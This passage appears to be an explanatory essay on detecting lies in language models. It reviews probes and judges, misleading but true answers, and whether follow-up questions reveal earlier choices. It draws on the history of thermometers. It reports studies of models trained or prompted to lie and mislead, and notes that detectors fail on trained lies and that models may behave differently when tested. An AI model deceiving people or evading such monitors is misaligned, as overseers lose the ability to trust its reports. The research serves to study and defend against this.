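|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

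Part of the drop comes from where the researchers set the threshold for calling an answer a lie. They chose each threshold in advance so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and by that measure the answer probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time. A threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues reran a well-known probe from 2025 and corrected how its code set the threshold, the share of lies the probe caught in one test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

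To find out whether training caused the rest of the drop, they produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so training probably reduced its performance. The answer probe and the unrelated questions scored about 0.5 even with the prompt, so they seem to fail on this sort of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. All 13 models came from two closely related ones, so other models might behave differently.

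The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies that showed up in the reasoning, which the judge reads. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Such a test can't include lies that leave no sign anywhere, so the scores may be too optimistic. They may also be too pessimistic, because if some of the reasoning was only habit, the test penalised the probes for missing lies that never happened.

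Labels in other tests look less reliable. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. In one published dataset of lies, an automated checker disputed the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lying and 13% of those labelled as honest, though the checker could be wrong too. Asking the model is no more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these studies used, falsely reported having hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

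How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. On GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, the best detector apart from the judge scored 0.91. Suppose it catches 91% of lies and passes 91% of honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 91 lies and 891 honest answers, so only about 9% of the answers it flags are lies. The detector could still help someone decide which conversations to read. Researchers can judge it for that purpose by whether it helps them catch harmful behaviour, so they don't need labels for belief. But it couldn't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a secret goal", which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach.

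### True statements that mislead

A perfect lie detector would still miss some deception. In an American court case, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether small language models can mislead without saying anything false. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that wasn't false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times.

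Berger then applied truth probes to all the answers. One set of probes was trained on statements alone, and another on statements that followed a question. The ranges cover the three models.

| What the probe saw | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| The statement after a question | 65–84% | 64–83% | 5–19% |

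Whether the probe got better or worse depends on what it is meant to detect. The second row is mostly an improvement for detecting deception, but partly a step backwards for reading what the model takes to be true, since the misleading answers weren't false and the probe should have passed them. Berger suggests that these probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. They might also be responding to answers that don't address the question, such as the one about predators.

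Berger accepts that picking a misleading answer on request may be a reflex or role-play, and proposes also probing for what the model thinks its listener believes. An answer would then count as deceptive if the model expected it to give the listener a false belief. This is closer to what deception is, but researchers would have to validate two measurements of belief.

A simpler remedy, which Smith and colleagues suggest, is to ask a model follow-up questions after a test and check its replies for known falsehoods. If the examiner had asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever held a personal account, he would have had to admit it, lie or refuse to answer.

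### The secret that wasn't there

Follow-up questions bring a problem of their own. Suppose someone asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". A few turns later they ask which number it chose, and it says 7. It is natural to think that the model had 7 in mind all along. Shkolnikov argues that this doesn't follow:

1. With fixed weights, the text so far determines the model's internal state.
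2. Every run of the game contains the same text up to and including "DONE".
3. At that point, a run that will later answer 7 is therefore in exactly the same state as one that will later answer 3.
4. So nothing in that state could have been the choice of 7 in one run and of 3 in the other.

The difference appears only when the software picks a token for the final answer. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for mistaking such an answer for a report of an earlier choice.

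The experiments fit the argument. When Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B were told to choose one of ten options secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt told them that their secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% probability, so they can evidently keep track of a choice that is stated in the prompt. When no choice had been made, repeated questions about it produced changing answers, much like the "drift" that another team had interpreted as a change in a model's beliefs. This drift almost disappeared when the prompt stated the choice.

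This argument is strong for choices that differ from run to run, but weaker against the neutral question in a trivia test. If a model says in every run that Paris is the capital of France, its answer may well come from information that was in the weights before anyone asked. Cases in between are harder, such as whether a model playing Werewolf already suspected a particular player, because asking may prompt it to form an opinion for the first time. Similarly, a model's reply to "did you lie?" may be a fresh judgment about the transcript instead of a memory of what it was doing.

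Chance can also produce a false answer that looks like a lie. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the two models preferred a true answer to a false one before the software picked either. In cases where the software could pick the false answer at all, about one answer in five was false, and often the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Labelling those false answers as lies would be a mistake, because they came from a random draw.

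### Measuring temperature before defining it

A scientist might reply that people often measure things before they can define them. They built thermometers long before they had a theory of temperature, and using thermometers helped them develop one. On this view, interpretability researchers should build the best detectors they can, compare them, and define belief later.

The philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describes a circular problem in the early history of thermometers. To work out the temperature from the height of mercury in a tube, we need to know how the height depends on temperature, but we can't test that relationship without already knowing the temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes give the general form of the problem. To infer X from Y, we need a rule X = f(Y), and we can't check the rule without independent values of X. In lie detection,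 X is the belief and Y is the activation.

At first, each thermometer maker used their own standard. The NYU notes quote Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that workmen marked their thermometers "without any agreement or reference to one another". Makers later agreed on fixed points, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils, but thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed between those points. With 0 and 100 set at freezing and boiling, when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

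In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he changed something that shouldn't matter, rather than trying to prove which type was right. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury one in crystal glass showed 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass showed 354°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault had to assume little more than that an object can't have two temperatures at once.

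Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault hadn't shown that air thermometers were correct. Confidence grew as other instruments gave similar readings. An air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C, although each instrument was open to doubt. Lord Kelvin's theory later supplied a definition of temperature, and scientists used it to correct the instruments that had helped them get that far. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration".

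So the objection is right that research can begin without an agreed definition. Regnault didn't need to know the true temperatures to run his test, and researchers can copy it without knowing what the model believes. They can change the wording, the training sentences or the layer, and see whether a probe's readings stay the same. Cooney and colleagues did something similar with their follow-up probe when they replaced "did you lie?" with questions about whether the answer was honest or truthful. Median accuracy hardly changed (0.82, 0.79 and 0.79), but accuracy on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, fell from 0.87 to 0.73 and 0.78. Many of the probes described earlier would fail a strict version of this test.

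A probe could pass this test and still measure the wrong quantity. Any reasonable probe should mark settled facts such as "Paris is in France" as true, so these facts work like the fixed points on a thermometer. But a probe for what experts accept agrees with a probe for truth at all of these points, just as alcohol and mercury thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees. It could also give steady readings everywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* describes an account on which good measurement needs both agreement between instruments and a fit with background theory about the quantity. Agreement helps to show that a reading reflects the object instead of the instrument, and the fit with theory helps to show that it is a reading of the right quantity.

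Psychology may be a closer comparison than physics. Psychologists check a questionnaire by seeing whether its results are consistent with those of other tests of the same trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a good statistical fit doesn't yet establish what a questionnaire measures. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that researchers who measure happiness often avoid theorising about what it is, which reduces the checking to a narrow technical exercise.

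### Could probes, behaviour and interventions check one another?

*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by a member of the evaluation organisation METR, suggests that if differently designed measures agree, they are probably detecting one common cause, though they could be detecting separate properties that happen to occur together. The essay adds that the evidence for a common cause gets stronger as the designs differ more and the measures agree in more situations.

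Probes, behavioural tests and interventions are different methods, so agreement among them would be hard to explain as an accident. Suppose a probe classifies "the bridge is open" as true, the model plans routes as if the bridge were open, and changing the activation changes the routes as expected. These results would make some other explanations unlikely, such as that the probe had found a record of expert opinion that the model ignores. But the three methods are less independent than an air thermometer and a thermocouple, because researchers usually use a probe to choose an intervention and judge its success by the model's behaviour. All three would also agree if the model merely accepted for planning purposes that the bridge is open, or if only its current persona believed it. They might converge on whatever is guiding the model's answers at the moment.

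Chang's history includes a warning about this. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, but critics preferred other methods. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judges that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's: "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

Regnault's assumption that an object has only one temperature at a time is harder to carry over to language models. Two thermometers in the same bath should agree, but two readings of a model may differ because a different persona is speaking or the conversation has moved on. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to hold the model, the conversation, the sentence and the speaker fixed. Even then, two kinds of probe might each give perfectly consistent readings but disagree with each other. Researchers couldn't use Regnault's method to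 choose between them, a point made in the NYU notes. They might then decide that "belief" covers two quantities, as Chalmers's separate labels allow.

The comparison with thermometers is hardest to sustain when a model might lie. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but a model's answer and a probe can disagree when both are working properly, because the model may be lying. Researchers would therefore have to show that the two agree when the model has no reason to lie, then assume that the probe still works when the model does have a reason. Henry Cavendish made a similar assumption, that mercury keeps contracting regularly down to its freezing point, and other instruments later supported his result. But water doesn't behave differently because someone is measuring its temperature, whereas a model that can tell when someone is testing it might. Cooney and colleagues found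 that even a smaller extrapolation can fail, as three detectors that did well on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to lie.

A sensible programme would move in small steps, using at least two kinds of evidence at each one. It could begin with ordinary questions, go on to mistaken beliefs, role-play and lies on request, and only then try lies that came from training. At each step, researchers could drop the instruments that stopped agreeing under changes that shouldn't matter, and revise their idea of belief if several good instruments disagreed. They could start without a finished definition of belief, but they would need some view of which changes shouldn't matter, which is already a small part of a theory of belief.

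### Searching without a target

Another option is to list what is in a network first and decide what to call it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool behind the Golden Gate Bridge result described earlier, is a second network that rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Training typically makes this total as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding the activation from the list)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list)

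The constant λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions over exact ones. The numbers, which can't be negative, are called features. The formula has no term for truth or belief, so the choice of target can't bias the search as it biases a probe. But the search still favours whatever a few active features can describe, so it might miss a belief spread across the whole network.

The features also have no labels at first, so researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate them and at what happens when they alter the features. A feature that is active on true sentences and inactive on false ones might represent what the model believes, or another property that coincides with truth on settled facts. To decide which, researchers need the same tests they would need for a probe.

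A long list of features also contains accidental matches. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of 34 million features was active on each of 20 labelled sentences. Each feature would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about 1 in a million, of matching all 20 labels, so around 32 features would match perfectly. Real features aren't random in this way, and using 40 sentences would remove almost all the accidental matches, but it wouldn't remove a feature that tracks expert opinion. Cooney and colleagues mention active features as a possible way to verify a belief that a model never expresses, but add that sufficiently reliable and general evidence can be hard to get this way.

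Perhaps human words like "belief" don't fit language models. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, and that we should invent new words for machine concepts. Researchers could call a statement "firm" for a model when a certain feature is active, and then study firmness without claiming that it is belief. That would prevent some confusion, but anyone who wants to know whether the model lied would still have to ask whether it believes the statements that are firm.
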